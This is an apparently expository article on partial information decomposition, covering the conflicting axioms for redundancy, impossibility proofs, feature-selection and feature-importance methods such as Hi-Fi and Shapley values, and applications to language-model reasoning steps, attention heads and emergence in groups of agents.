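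PID assigns information to whole features and their combinations, not to individual values of a feature. For the bicycle rentals, it could estimate how much of the hour's information about demand the temperature also provides, but it would not show which hours matter. The distributed bottleneck's distinguishability matrices do show which hours matter, but a low allocation of information to temperature could simply mean that it repeats what the hour provides.

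The two approaches can be used together. In a study of sudoku, Murphy and colleagues used a bottleneck to select part of each square's information and O-information to measure the balance of redundancy and synergy among the parts.

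## Why there is no agreed way to divide information

The longest-running dispute about partial information decomposition concerns the *two-bit copy*, in which X1 and X2 are independent fair coins and the target records both, so Y = (X1, X2). Intuitively, each coin provides its own bit and the two share nothing. I_min, the original measure of Williams and Beer, instead gives 1 redundant bit, no unique information and 1 synergistic bit. Whatever value Y takes, learning either coin's result raises that value's probability from a quarter to a half, which is 1 bit of information. I_min counts the smaller of the two coins' amounts as redundant, and here that is always 1 bit. This accounts for everything each coin provides alone, so neither has unique information, and the other bit of the 2-bit total is counted as synergistic.

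In the four-feature example, Y = (X1, X3 XOR X4) and X2 copies X1. This example contains the two-bit copy, because X3 XOR X4 is a fair coin independent of X1. I_min therefore counts one bit as shared between X1 and the pair (X3, X4).

Answers other than zero are also defensible. Liardi and colleagues point out that one can also treat the target of the two-bit copy as a single variable with four values, A, B, C and D. If both coins are 0, the target is A. X1 then rules out C and D, and X2 rules out B and D. Both rule out D, and Finn and Lizier argue that such common exclusions count as shared information. The measure of Makkeh and colleagues gives 0.415 bits, because learning that at least one of X1 and X2 is 0 raises the probability of A from a quarter to a third. Published measures therefore give 0, 0.415 and 1 bit for the same two coins.

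### Four reasonable requirements

Researchers tried to settle such cases by listing properties that any good measure should have. Four of them cause most of the trouble:

- No atom is negative. Atoms are meant to be amounts of information, and mutual information is never negative.
- Labels do not matter. Writing the values of the target as A to D instead of as pairs of digits leaves every atom unchanged.
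- The *identity property* concerns a target that simply records two features. The information they share about it must equal the information they carry about each other, I(X1;X2). For independent features, this is zero.
- The *target chain rule* concerns a target with two parts, Y1 and Y2. The redundancy about both parts must equal the redundancy about Y1 plus the redundancy about Y2 for someone who already knows Y1.

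Every property on the list except the identity property has a counterpart for mutual information. Harder and colleagues introduced the identity property to rule out the result that I_min gives for the two-bit copy.

### Three bits that do not fit into two

In 2014 Rauh and colleagues showed that these requirements conflict. They used an example called the *XOR-source-copy*, in which X1 and X2 are independent fair coins, X3 is X1 XOR X2, and the target records all three. The argument, in the form that Matthias and colleagues give it, has four steps:

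1. Any two of the coins determine the third, so Y has only four values and carries 2 bits. Knowing Y is the same as knowing X1 and X2, or any other two of the coins.
2. X1 and X2 are independent, so by the identity property they share nothing about the target (X1, X2). Y is that target with different labels, so they share nothing about Y either.
3. X3 is independent of X1 and also of X2. By the same reasoning, no two of the coins share anything about Y.
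4. Each coin alone carries 1 bit about Y, which adds up to 3 bits, but together they carry only 2. If no atom is negative, at least one atom must count towards more than one coin, so two of the coins do share something.

The last two steps contradict each other. So with three features, no measure can combine non-negative atoms, indifference to labels and the identity property. Matthias and colleagues extended the proof to any larger number of features and showed that it needs the identity property only for independent features. They also stated that the proof relies on relabeling, which was left implicit in the original. With two features, the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues satisfies all three requirements.

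Liardi and colleagues suggest that this example is awkward because the lattice has no atom for a bit that is redundant without being shared. Any two of the three coins determine the third, so the group contains a redundant bit, even though no two coins share information.

### One target taken in two orders

In December 2025 Matthias and colleagues proved that dropping the identity property, the most disputed of the four, still leaves the other three incompatible, even with two features. They again take two independent coins, but the target now consists of X1 and Z, where Z = X1 XOR X2. These parts determine both coins, so the target is the two-bit copy with different labels.

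Applying the chain rule to X1 first gives a total of zero shared information. X2 carries no information about X1, so the coins share none about X1. Once X1 is known, X1 itself can add nothing about Z, so the coins share no information about Z given X1.

If we start with Z instead, neither coin alone carries any information about it, so they share none. Once Z is known, each coin determines the other, so each fully determines X1 and they share 1 bit about it. The total is 1 bit. The order of the parts is only a matter of labeling, so the two totals should be equal.

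Allowing negative atoms is not enough to escape this result. The proof uses only two elementary rules: a feature with no information about the target shares none, and two features that each determine the target share all of it. Ince's measure allows negative atoms but obeys both rules, so it must violate the chain rule. The measure of Makkeh and colleagues satisfies the chain rule because it breaks the first of them:

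| Calculation | First part | Second part, given the first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary rules, X1 first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elementary rules, Z first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Makkeh and colleagues, X1 first | 0.415 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Makkeh and colleagues, Z first | −0.585 | 1 | 0.415 |

The totals now agree, but only because X2 shares 0.415 bits about X1, a coin of which it is independent.

Liardi and colleagues, who independently proved a closely related result, explain the conflict by how learning part of the target changes the relationship between the sources. Learning Z makes two unrelated coins copies of each other, while learning X1 makes one of them a constant. Mutual information avoids the problem because it concerns one source at a time, but redundancy depends on what several sources have in common, which can appear or disappear as one learns more.

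### When some features are already known

A doctor who knows a patient's age may want to know what information two further tests share about a disease. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (Gutknecht, October 2026) compares two ways to find out. The first is to decompose the information from all the features, discard the atoms that age provides by itself, and regroup the rest according to which test makes them available. The second is to decompose the information from the two tests separately at each age and average the results. The two methods always agree only if redundancy obeys a *source chain rule*, a version of the chain rule in which features are known instead of parts of the target. Gutknecht proved that with three or more features, no measure can satisfy this rule and also keep every atom non-negative.

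In a small counterexample, the known feature X3 and the target Y are independent fair coin flips. The other features are X1 = X3 OR Y and X2 = X3 AND Y.

| X3 | Y | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When X3 is 0, X1 equals Y and X2 is always 0. When X3 is 1, X2 equals Y and X1 is always 1. For someone who knows X3, only one of X1 and X2 is informative in each case, so the two features share no information about Y.

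Without X3, X1 and X2 carry 0.311 bits each about Y but only 0.5 bits together. The separate amounts add up to 0.123 bits more than the joint amount, so if no atom is negative, X1 and X2 must share at least that much. X3 alone carries no information about Y, so it can't also provide what they share. Regrouping the atoms therefore leaves at least 0.123 shared bits, while recalculating for each value of X3 leaves none.

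With I_min, regrouping gives 0.5 bits and recalculating gives zero, which is the largest gap possible with non-negative atoms. The measure of Makkeh and colleagues gives zero for both, but only with two atoms of −0.25 bits. Gutknecht concludes that anyone who insists on non-negative atoms has to explain what each result means, since both are meant to describe what the features share once X3 is known.

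### Nineteen measures compared

Liardi and colleagues checked 19 measures against about 20 properties. Relabeling changes none of the measures. Only two, those of Makkeh and colleagues and of Finn and Lizier, satisfy the target chain rule, and both allow negative atoms. Eight do not give a full decomposition for more than two features. Only three, including I_min, guarantee non-negative atoms for three or more features. All three violate the identity property even for independent features, as they must, by the argument of Rauh and colleagues.

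The measure of Bertschinger and colleagues satisfies the most properties (16), and Ince's satisfies the fewest (five). These counts are a poor guide to quality because the properties overlap heavily. Liardi and colleagues found that about a quarter of the properties capture the main differences between the measures. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure is also limited to two features, where fewer of the conflicts arise.

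Researchers have entered the known theorems into an automatic theorem prover to find the largest sets of compatible properties. For two features, the largest set that keeps Williams and Beer's original axioms leaves out only the target chain rule. For more than two, it also leaves out the requirement that atoms be non-negative. No existing measure satisfies every property in any of the largest sets, so either better measures are possible or some conflicts between the properties have yet to be discovered.

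The choice of measure matters for ordinary data as well as for logic puzzles. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, describe the full range of answers for two features when no atom is negative:

max(0, I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − I(X1,X2;Y)) ≤ Red ≤ min(I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y))

In the example of two independent witnesses to a coin toss, each witness's report provides 0.53 bits of information about the toss, and the two together provide 0.74. The redundant information, Red, can be anything from 0.32 to 0.53 bits. Hi-Fi, a method for scoring features, gives the lowest value, with 0.32 redundant bits, 0.21 unique bits for each witness and no synergy. The measure of Bertschinger and colleagues gives the highest, with 0.53 redundant bits, no unique information and 0.21 bits of synergy. Two analysts using the same probabilities could therefore disagree about whether each witness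 contributes any unique information.

The range shrinks to a single answer only if one of the features carries no information alone or adds nothing to the other. In the four-feature example, this condition holds for X1 and X2 and for X3 and X4. It fails for the grouped inputs (X1, X3) and (X2, X4), where Red can be anything from 0 to 1 bit. Hi-Fi gives zero redundancy and zero synergy for these inputs because the two cancel.

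### What each way out costs

Most measures do not satisfy the target chain rule, so redundancy about a complex target cannot be calculated one part at a time. A neuroscientist who decomposes the information about a stimulus's color, and then the information about its shape given the color, may get a different total redundancy by starting with the shape.

Another option is to accept negative atoms and interpret them as misinformation, as Makkeh and colleagues do for the −0.585 redundant bits in the XOR of two coins. Matthias and colleagues extend this interpretation to the 0.585 unique bits assigned to each coin. The information the coins share lowers the probability of the actual target from a half to a third, and the unique information from either coin raises it back to a half.

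This interpretation is coherent, but under it an atom is no longer an amount of information that someone could use or transmit. Ranking features by unique information would also raise the rank of a coin that is useless by itself. Matthias and colleagues place the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a measure with negative atoms.

A less popular option is to let labels matter. According to Liardi and colleagues, Chicharro has argued that redundancy may legitimately depend on how the target is composed. Matthias and colleagues show what this would involve by applying I_min to each part of the target in turn, given the parts before it, and adding up the results. The atoms are never negative and satisfy the target chain rule and the identity property. However, they depend on the order of the target's parts. For the target (X1, Z), each coin gets 1 unique bit, while for (Z, X1) there is 1 redundant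 bit and 1 synergistic bit.

The four-feature example is just as sensitive to how the target is written. With the target written as (X1, X3 XOR X4), the method gives the intuitive answer that X1 and X2 share 1 bit and X3 and X4 jointly provide another. Writing the target as (X1 XOR X3 XOR X4, X1) only renames its four values, but the method then finds a bit that X1, X2 and the pair (X3, X4) all share, which is the error I_min makes. This dependence might be acceptable when the parts of a target have a natural meaning, but a target such as a list of diagnoses or a model's predicted class may have no parts.

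The remaining option is to define synergy separately from redundancy. In most decompositions, a rule called *inclusion–exclusion* links the two. It calculates how much information at least one feature can provide by adding the separate amounts and subtracting the overlaps. In the XOR-source-copy, if no two coins share anything, the rule gives 3 bits, although the target has only 2. Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, therefore abandons the rule and uses two definitions:

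- Redundancy is the most information about Y that a variable can carry if one could imitate its relation to Y by randomly altering any one of the features.
- *Union information* is the least information about Y that a variable can carry if one could imitate every feature's relation to Y by randomly altering that variable. Synergy is the total information minus the union information.

Both quantities work for any number of features and are never negative, but the parts no longer add up to the total. Suppose the two coins of the two-bit copy agree 80% of the time, so that together they carry 1.72 bits. Kolchinsky's redundancy is then zero, so each coin has 1 bit that is not redundant. The synergy is also zero, so the parts add up to 2 bits, 0.28 more than the total. Matthias and colleagues object that the result is no longer a decomposition of mutual information, and that at least one of the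 parts cannot mean what its name suggests.

### Redundancy as a bottleneck

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial information decomposition*, showed that this kind of redundancy is the solution to a bottleneck problem. In the *redundancy bottleneck*, chance selects one of the features, and S records which one. An encoder receives S and the value of the selected feature and produces a code U. The best encoder minimizes

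β I(U;S|Y) − I(U;Y|S)

The first term is the *leak*, the information U provides about which feature it came from to someone who knows the target. The second is the information U provides about the target to someone who knows which feature U came from. β sets the penalty per leaked bit (Kolchinsky's β is the inverse). An ordinary bottleneck penalizes every bit taken from the input, whereas this one penalizes only the leak.

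If the code U reveals nothing about which feature it came from, the most information it can provide about the target equals the redundancy Kolchinsky defined earlier. Any of the features could have supplied the code, so the information must be available from all of them.

In one of his examples, the target is three independent coins, Y1, Y2 and Y3. The features X1 and X2 both record Y1 and Y2, while X3 records Y1 and Y3, so each feature carries 2 bits. With no leak, U can transmit only Y1, the coin that all three features record, so the redundancy is 1 bit.

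To provide 2 bits, the encoder must also send Y2 when the source is X1 or X2, and Y3 when it is X3. Half the time Y2 and Y3 are equal and reveal nothing about the source. When they differ, someone who knows the target can tell whether the source was X3. With three equally likely sources, this gives them 0.918 bits of information, so the average leak is 0.459 bits. Kolchinsky also calculates each feature's contribution to the leak. When the contribution is about 0.25 bits, X1 and X2 provide 2 bits each, but X3 provides only 1. This shows that X1 and X2 are the more redundant features, without a search through every subset.

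The four-feature example is the same problem without the common coin Y1, if the three sources are X1, X2 and the pair (X3, X4). The method avoids I_min's error because it gives zero redundancy for the three sources. For X1 and X2 alone, it gives 1 bit of redundancy, which is correct.

Allowing a small leak also makes the measure more stable. In the two-bit copy, Kolchinsky's strict redundancy is 1 bit if the coins always agree, but it drops to zero if they ever disagree, however rarely. With a permitted leak of 0.01 bits, it falls gradually instead. Real measurements seldom match perfectly, so this is a considerable advantage. But the analyst has to choose the size of the permitted leak and how often each feature is selected, and the result depends on both choices.

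The redundancy bottleneck uses only each feature's separate relation to the target, so it can't distinguish two independent witnesses from one witness and an exact copy. It gives 0.53 bits of redundancy in both cases, although a second independent witness adds 0.21 bits about the target and a copy adds none. Some measures count those 0.21 bits as synergy and others count them as unique information. Kolchinsky leaves the connection between bottlenecks and synergy to future work.

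## Dividing information among features in practice

Some practical methods avoid the disagreement over redundancy because they need only sums of atoms, and every measure gives the same sums. Wollstadt and colleagues use one such sum for feature selection, where the aim is a small set of features that together predict the target well. Suppose S is the set chosen so far and F is a candidate. F is worth adding if it provides unique information, or synergistic information together with S, but not if it repeats what S already provides. The two useful parts add up to the conditional mutual information:

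I(F;Y|S) = Unq_F + Syn

By itself, F carries I(F;Y) = Unq_F + Red, so

I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|S) = Red − Syn

If a candidate scores higher alone than it does given S, the difference is information that S already provides. If it scores higher given S, the difference is synergy, which the candidate's standalone score does not include.

### Adding one feature at a time

Testing every subset quickly becomes impossible, so Wollstadt and colleagues build the set step by step:

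1. Calculate I(F;Y|S) for each remaining feature and take the highest.
2. Shuffle the data repeatedly to see how high this value gets by chance, and add the feature only if it clearly exceeds that level.
3. Repeat until no remaining feature passes the test.
4. Remove any chosen feature that no longer adds significant information to the others.

Wollstadt and colleagues compared this with the same procedure using I(F;Y) in step 1. They used simulated data with known relevant features, in 100 runs of 1,000 samples each. The three Friedman models are standard formulas for testing feature selection, to which the team added irrelevant features. The time-series model has seven inputs that drive the target and two that only repeat information from the others.

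| Data | Relevant features found, conditional score | Relevant features found, single score | Irrelevant features chosen, conditional score | Irrelevant features chosen, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman I | 100% | 81.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Friedman II | 50.5% | 56.8% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Friedman III | 3.5% | 3.3% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Time series | 99.6% | 54.7% | 3.0% | 7.5% |

The conditional score was much better on two datasets and no better on the others. On Friedman II it missed half the relevant features, but a simple predictor had lower error with the two it selected than with any other subset. On Friedman III the information was almost entirely synergistic, and both scores failed.

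A search that adds one feature at a time finds synergy only between a candidate and the features it has already chosen, so it can't find a pair whose members are both useless alone. In the four-feature example, Y = (X1, X3 XOR X4) and X2 copies X1. The search first adds X1 or X2, which each carry 1 bit. If it adds X1, then X2 adds nothing, and neither X3 nor X4 adds anything without the other, so the search stops with half of the information. It can find a measurement of noise that helps to correct a corrupted signal, because the signal is informative alone and is added first.

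The choice of PID measure does not affect which features the algorithm selects, but it affects how Wollstadt and colleagues describe them. They sorted continuous values into five bins, applied the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues, and found that adding two independent inputs produced both redundancy and synergy. They expect other measures to give similar results. However, the version of Hi-Fi that works in bits never assigns redundancy to two independent features, so the redundancy they found depends on the measure.

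### Explaining data or choosing a small set

A selection method should give X2 no credit once it has X1. But a scientist who wants to know which measurements are related to a disease would be misled by a score of zero for X2. Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, designed a score for this second purpose. They set out three requirements:

- Removing one feature never raises the importance of another.
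- Adding a redundant feature leaves the existing scores unchanged, and exact duplicates get equal scores.
- A feature has positive importance exactly when a causal path connects it to the target or the two have a common cause.

To score X_i, the method first transforms the features into a set S_i that is independent of X_i but, together with X_i, keeps all the information about the target. The score is what X_i adds to this set:

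I(S_i, X_i; Y) − I(S_i; Y)

In practice, a trained model's accuracy replaces mutual information. Janssen and colleagues proved that the score meets the requirements for data that follow a multivariate normal distribution, under an assumption that links statistical dependence to causal structure. An earlier method scores each feature by the largest gain it gives to any subset, so the number of models to train grows exponentially with the number of features. The new method's running time grows only slightly faster than the number of features. It also outperformed the earlier method on simulated and real data, particularly when correlated features interacted or some features were unrelated to the target.

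In the four-feature example, removing everything that depends on X1 leaves X3 and X4, which provide 1 bit. Adding X1 raises the total to 2 bits, so X1 scores 1 bit, and so does X2. X3 is independent of the other features, so removing dependence on X3 leaves them unchanged, and adding X3 contributes 1 bit. The same is true of X4. The scores correctly identify all four features as related to the target, but they add up to 4 bits, twice the available information, and do not distinguish the copies from the XOR pair.

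A feature worth selecting can also receive a score of zero. Suppose the target is a signal, one feature is the signal plus noise, and another is the noise alone. A selection method should keep both features, because subtracting the noise from the first recovers the signal exactly. The score of Janssen and colleagues gives the noise zero, because removing the noise from the first feature leaves the signal itself, to which the noise adds nothing. This is the intended result, since the noise has no causal connection to the signal.

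Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, try to serve both aims by giving each feature three numbers. The first is the information it carries alone, I(X_i;Y). The others are

synergy = max I(X_i;Y|S) − I(X_i;Y)

redundancy = max I(X_i;Y|S) − I(X_i;Y|all others)

where the maximum is over all sets S of other features. For X1 the three numbers are 1, 0 and 1, because X1 is fully informative alone and useless given X2. For X3 they are 0, 1 and 0. The method also records which partners produce each effect, so it links X1 with X2, and X3 with X4.

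To select features, the method first keeps every feature that adds information to all the others combined, here X3 and X4. It then considers the rest in order of their largest possible contribution and skips any that share information with a feature already chosen. It therefore adds X1 or X2 but not both, which gives a smallest sufficient set.

Unlike PID atoms, these numbers depend only on ordinary mutual information, so there is no redundancy measure to choose. Finding the maximum exactly would mean testing every subset, so Westphal and colleagues use a shortcut whose running time grows with the square of the number of features. The shortcut assumes that other features never combine synergistically to reveal X_i. This assumption fails for three coins when the third is the XOR of the other two.

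On eight artificial datasets, Westphal and colleagues' method always selected the best set of features. Wollstadt and colleagues' method did so on five and found no relevant features on the other three, where the information was purely synergistic. Permutation importance, the increase in a model's error when a feature's values are shuffled, failed on five of the eight. Westphal and colleagues designed three of the datasets to illustrate problems their method solves, so the comparison favors it somewhat.

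The results on real data are harder to check. For California house prices, latitude and longitude were informative mainly together, and distance from the ocean was redundant with longitude, as the state's geography suggests. In breast cancer data, the gene CDK6 was synergistic with several others. Westphal and colleagues link this to evidence that CDK6 becomes overactive in cancer cells and stops varying with the genes it regulates. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

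### Shapley values

The *Shapley value*, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in game theory in 1953, divides a group's payoff among its members. With information about the target as the payoff, the share of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × I(X_i;Y|S), summed over all sets S of other features

where n is the number of features and |S| is the size of the set. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount a feature adds when the features arrive in random order.

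The four features can be added in 24 orders. X1 adds 1 bit in the 12 orders where it comes before X2, and X2 adds 1 bit in the other 12. X3 adds 1 bit in the 12 orders where it comes after X4, and X4 adds 1 bit in the other 12. Each feature adds nothing in the rest of the orders, so it receives 0.5 bits on average.

The shares add up to the correct total of 2 bits, but a copied feature gets the same share as a feature in an XOR pair. This matters because an analyst can drop X2 without losing information, whereas dropping X3 loses a whole bit. The same problem occurs with more features. If ten features are all copies of one coin that is the target, each gets 0.1 bits. Each also gets 0.1 bits if the features are ten separate coins and the target is whether an odd number landed heads.

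With two features, the PID equations show exactly what the average combines:

φ_1 = ½ [I(X1;Y) + I(X1;Y|X2)] = Unq1 + ½ (Red + Syn)

With two features, the Shapley value gives each feature its unique information plus half of the redundancy and half of the synergy. This total is the same under every PID measure. In the AND gate, each coin gets 0.405 bits whether the redundancy is measured as 0.311 bits or 0.10 bits.

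PID separates the parts that this average merges, but it is considerably harder to use. Four features have four Shapley values but 166 PID atoms, and calculating the atoms requires choosing a measure. Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation because they require the information in every subset of features, but they can be estimated by sampling random orders.

### Decomposing prediction error

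Hi-Fi needs only a prediction model and three numbers for each feature. Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, start from the reduction in a model's average squared error when feature X joins a set S:

L_S = error(S) − error(S and X)

They then vary S among the other features and compare three values of L: the smallest, the largest, and the value with no other features, L_∅. These give

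unique = min L_S

redundant = L_∅ − min L_S

synergistic = max L_S − L_∅

The three parts add up to the largest reduction in error that X can provide. If X doesn't reduce the error any further once some set of other features is known, X has no unique part. The method finds the sets by adding one feature at a time and running a test on shuffled data at each step.

Replacing L_S with I(X;Y|S) gives the version in bits. The table compares this version with the other scores in the four-feature example.

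| Method | X1 and X2, each | X3 and X4, each |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Janssen and colleagues | 1 | 1 |
| Westphal and colleagues | 1 alone, 0 synergistic, 1 redundant | 0 alone, 1 synergistic, 0 redundant |
| Hi-Fi | 0 unique, 1 redundant, 0 synergistic | 0 unique, 0 redundant, 1 synergistic |

The last two methods differ when a synergistic feature has a copy. Suppose X5 is a copy of X4. Hi-Fi still classifies X4 as purely synergistic, because it measures redundancy as a loss relative to the information a feature provides alone, and X4 provides none alone. The method of Westphal and colleagues adds 1 bit of redundancy, which correctly shows that X4 is now replaceable.

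The error version and the bit version can also give different amounts of synergy. Let Y be the sum of two independent fair coins, each scored 0 or 1. Either coin alone carries 0.5 bits about Y, and the two together carry 1.5, so there are at least 0.5 bits of synergy. The variance of Y is 0.5, and each coin removes 0.25 of it whether or not the other is known, so by squared error both contributions are entirely unique. The squared-error result fits the common view that an interaction is a departure from simple addition. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the error version sacrifices some of the rigor of information theory.

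The best real-world illustration of Hi-Fi uses 4.75 million simulated protons and pions, with six detector measurements for each particle. Velocity had a large unique part. Momentum had a small unique part but was synergistic with velocity, because together they determine a particle's mass, and protons are heavier than pions. Leaving features out of the full model one at a time identified only velocity and momentum as important. Hi-Fi also showed that the scattering angle and the two energy readings are informative but largely redundant with velocity and momentum.

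The results depend on the model. With a linear regression, X3 and X4 would appear to contribute nothing, because the model cannot represent XOR. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the analysis with several models. The 2025 paper *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* extends the method to single cases by calculating the change in error for each case separately, so the average over all cases equals the original score.

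### How much the measure matters

In November 2026, Van Santen and colleagues compared the bit version of Hi-Fi with *minimum mutual information* (MMI), a redundancy measure common in neuroscience. Hi-Fi sets redundancy to the lowest value that non-negative atoms allow, and MMI sets it to the highest, which is the smaller of the amounts of information the two features carry separately. MMI therefore gives the most synergy, while Hi-Fi gives the least synergy and the most unique information. Under MMI, the weaker feature has no unique information, and everything it adds to the stronger one counts as synergy.

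To see how much this matters, Van Santen and colleagues simulated 600 cases in which two features affect the odds of a yes-or-no outcome without interacting. MMI gave synergy of more than 1% of the total information in 86% of them. In 46%, it gave synergy although redundancy was at least as large, so Hi-Fi gave none. Over all the cases, another non-negative measure could eliminate 68% of MMI's synergy. When the features did interact, the figure was still 44%.

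Which measure is conservative therefore depends on the claim. Hi-Fi gives low estimates of synergy but high estimates of unique information, which analysts of feature importance often want to establish. MMI does the opposite. Van Santen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range alongside any single measure.

Hi-Fi is conservative, so it can also miss real effects, as it does for the grouped inputs (X1, X3) and (X2, X4), where redundancy and synergy cancel. Van Santen and colleagues propose a measure between the extremes that avoids this. It compares the data with the most random distribution that preserves the relationship between each pair of the three variables. Any remaining information depends on all three variables together and counts as synergy. A standard statistical test can show whether it exceeds chance. For the grouped inputs, this measure gives 1 bit of redundancy and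 1 bit of synergy.

With three or more features, Hi-Fi's parts do not form a single decomposition. A feature can be redundant with one set of partners and synergistic with another, so analysts should not add the parts up across features. The search can also miss synergy entirely because it adds partners one at a time. If the target is the XOR of three coins, a coin remains uninformative when paired with either of the others, so the search adds no partners and finds no synergy.

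Liardi and colleagues suggest choosing a measure by deciding what independent features should contribute. If the features jointly produce the target, one might expect each to contribute only unique information. If they are partial observations of the target, it makes more sense to let their information overlap. For data with many features and few samples, Liardi and colleagues also recommend measures that change smoothly with the data.

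Synergy in real data can be so small that these choices matter a great deal. *When Does Synergy Help Active Feature Acquisition?* (2026) tested 351 pairs of clinical measurements in 12,000 patients using I_min. The most synergistic pair, level of consciousness and blood oxygen, had only 0.0127 bits of synergy. Of the 51 pairs that passed the test in half of the patients, 36 passed again in the other half, so the effects were not just noise. But I_min never gives less synergy than the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues, so even these small amounts could be smaller under that measure.

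### Repetition in a language model's reasoning

The sources in a decomposition can also be components of a model or pieces of its output. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) uses the same three parts as Hi-Fi and finds a negative unique part for one attention head in a language model. Adding that head worsens the prediction in the head's least favorable context but improves it in others.

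In October 2026, Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, applied PID to the text that models write before they answer. They split the reasoning into paragraphs and treat each as a step. One source is the current step, the other is all the earlier steps, and the target is the final answer. To estimate the atoms, they convert the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, sort these into discrete categories and apply the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues. The score for a step is

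Red − η × max(Unq, Syn)

where Unq is the unique information in the current step and η is at least 1. A positive score marks the step as repetitive.

A step that only repeats earlier content adds no information to the earlier steps, so its unique and synergistic parts are zero under every non-negative measure. The choice of measure matters when a step repeats earlier content only in part. Suppose the answer is yes or no, and two steps reach it independently, each with 90% accuracy. With η = 2, the second step is repetitive under the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues, which gives 0.53 − 2 × 0.21 = 0.11, but not under Hi-Fi, which gives 0.32 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.10.

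Halder and colleagues illustrate synergy with a problem whose steps calculate 3x and 2y and whose answer is 3x + 2y, but whether this example has synergy depends on the values x and y can take. If x and y are independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, the four possible answers are 0, 2, 3 and 5. Each answer therefore determines both steps, as in the two-bit copy, and under the study's measure, each step has 1 bit of unique information and there is no synergy. Synergy can appear only when different values of x and y give the same answer. For example, the answer is 6 both when x = 2 and y = 0 and when x = 0 and y = 3.

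On a benchmark where annotators had marked redundant steps, the score was more than 10 percentage points more accurate at identifying them than methods based on similarity of meaning or on information gain. This is the study's most direct evidence, because the annotations do not depend on PID.

Halder and colleagues also counted the repetitive steps in each piece of reasoning. On grade-school math problems, the rank correlation between this score and the length of the reasoning was 0.91 for QwQ-32B, 0.95 for a distilled DeepSeek model and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. Longer reasoning tends to contain more repetitive steps even if their share stays the same, so part of this correlation is automatic unless the score is adjusted for length.

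They then trained a smaller model on sets of reasoning with different average scores. When the training data was less repetitive, another language model judged the trained model's reasoning to be more efficient (the correlation between repetition and efficiency was −0.97), and performance on the problems changed little. The score is therefore useful for choosing training data, but shorter training examples could produce much the same effect, so the result does not show that PID is necessary.

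### Emergence as synergy

Researchers often call a capability *emergent* if a whole system has it but its parts do not. In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that such claims are too informal to compare or dispute. They propose calling a system's behavior emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. The same test could apply to attention heads, groups of AI agents, and people working with AI.

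Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded the strength of each attention head's output from token to token and decomposed the information for every pair of heads. In several language models, synergy was strongest in the middle layers, and redundancy dominated the early and late layers. Networks with random weights did not show this pattern. Removing the most synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones. The study used MMI, so another measure could change the amounts of synergy and possibly the ranking of heads. The removal result is stronger evidence that the selected heads matter, because it does not depend on whether the quantity used to select them is called synergy.

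In the second example, an experiment by Riedl, ten language-model agents each propose a number, and the sum must match a hidden number. The agents do not see one another's guesses and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. One test of emergence uses the current states of two agents as the sources and both of their later states as the target. Any synergy counts as a capacity for emergence.

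With MMI, this test can indicate emergence even when the agents don't interact. Suppose two agents each toss a coin once and repeat the result forever. Their later states copy their current ones, so this is the two-bit copy, for which MMI gives 1 bit of synergy, while Hi-Fi and the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues give none. Riedl and Rosas describe MMI as an upper bound on redundancy, but the PID equations make it an upper bound on synergy too, and a cautious claim of emergence needs a lower bound. Riedl's experiment partly addresses this problem, because the results held with a second redundancy measure and with a comparison that accounts for agents repeating their own past behavior.

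A second test needs no redundancy measure. For a signal V that describes the whole group, such as the error in its total, it calculates

Ψ = I(V_now;V_later) − Σ I(X_k,now;V_later), summed over the agents

If V depends only on the agents' current states and Ψ is positive, the agents together carry more information about the later signal than the sum of what they carry separately. Every non-negative decomposition must then include some synergy. The test can miss synergy when there is also redundancy. In the four-feature example, the corresponding difference is 2 − (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0, even though one bit is synergistic.

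Both tests gave significantly positive results for the groups of agents. But neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted whether a group succeeded. Groups did better only when they had both, which Riedl and Rosas interpret as a need for shared goals and complementary roles. The choice of measure could matter, because switching from Hi-Fi to MMI adds the same number of bits to redundancy and to synergy.

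## Whether information shows what a model relies on

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will die. An analyst trains a second model on the same records with a distributed bottleneck, and it takes 2 bits from the patients' age and none from their weight. The analyst concludes that the hospital's model relies on age and ignores weight, and that survival depends on age but not on weight. This conclusion needs four premises:

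1. The figures of 2 bits and zero are accurate.
2. The information a feature carries is information that a model can use.
3. The hospital's model uses the same information as the model with the bottleneck.
4. The outcome depends, in the world, on the features that a model uses.

Any of these can fail while the others hold.

### Guaranteeing a number of bits

Nobody can guarantee a large amount of mutual information from a realistic number of samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any procedure that takes N samples of X and Y and returns a number that is at most I(X;Y) with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. They proved that for 50 or more samples, the number will almost always (with at least 96% probability) be no higher than

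(2 ln N + 5) / ln 2 bits

This is 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

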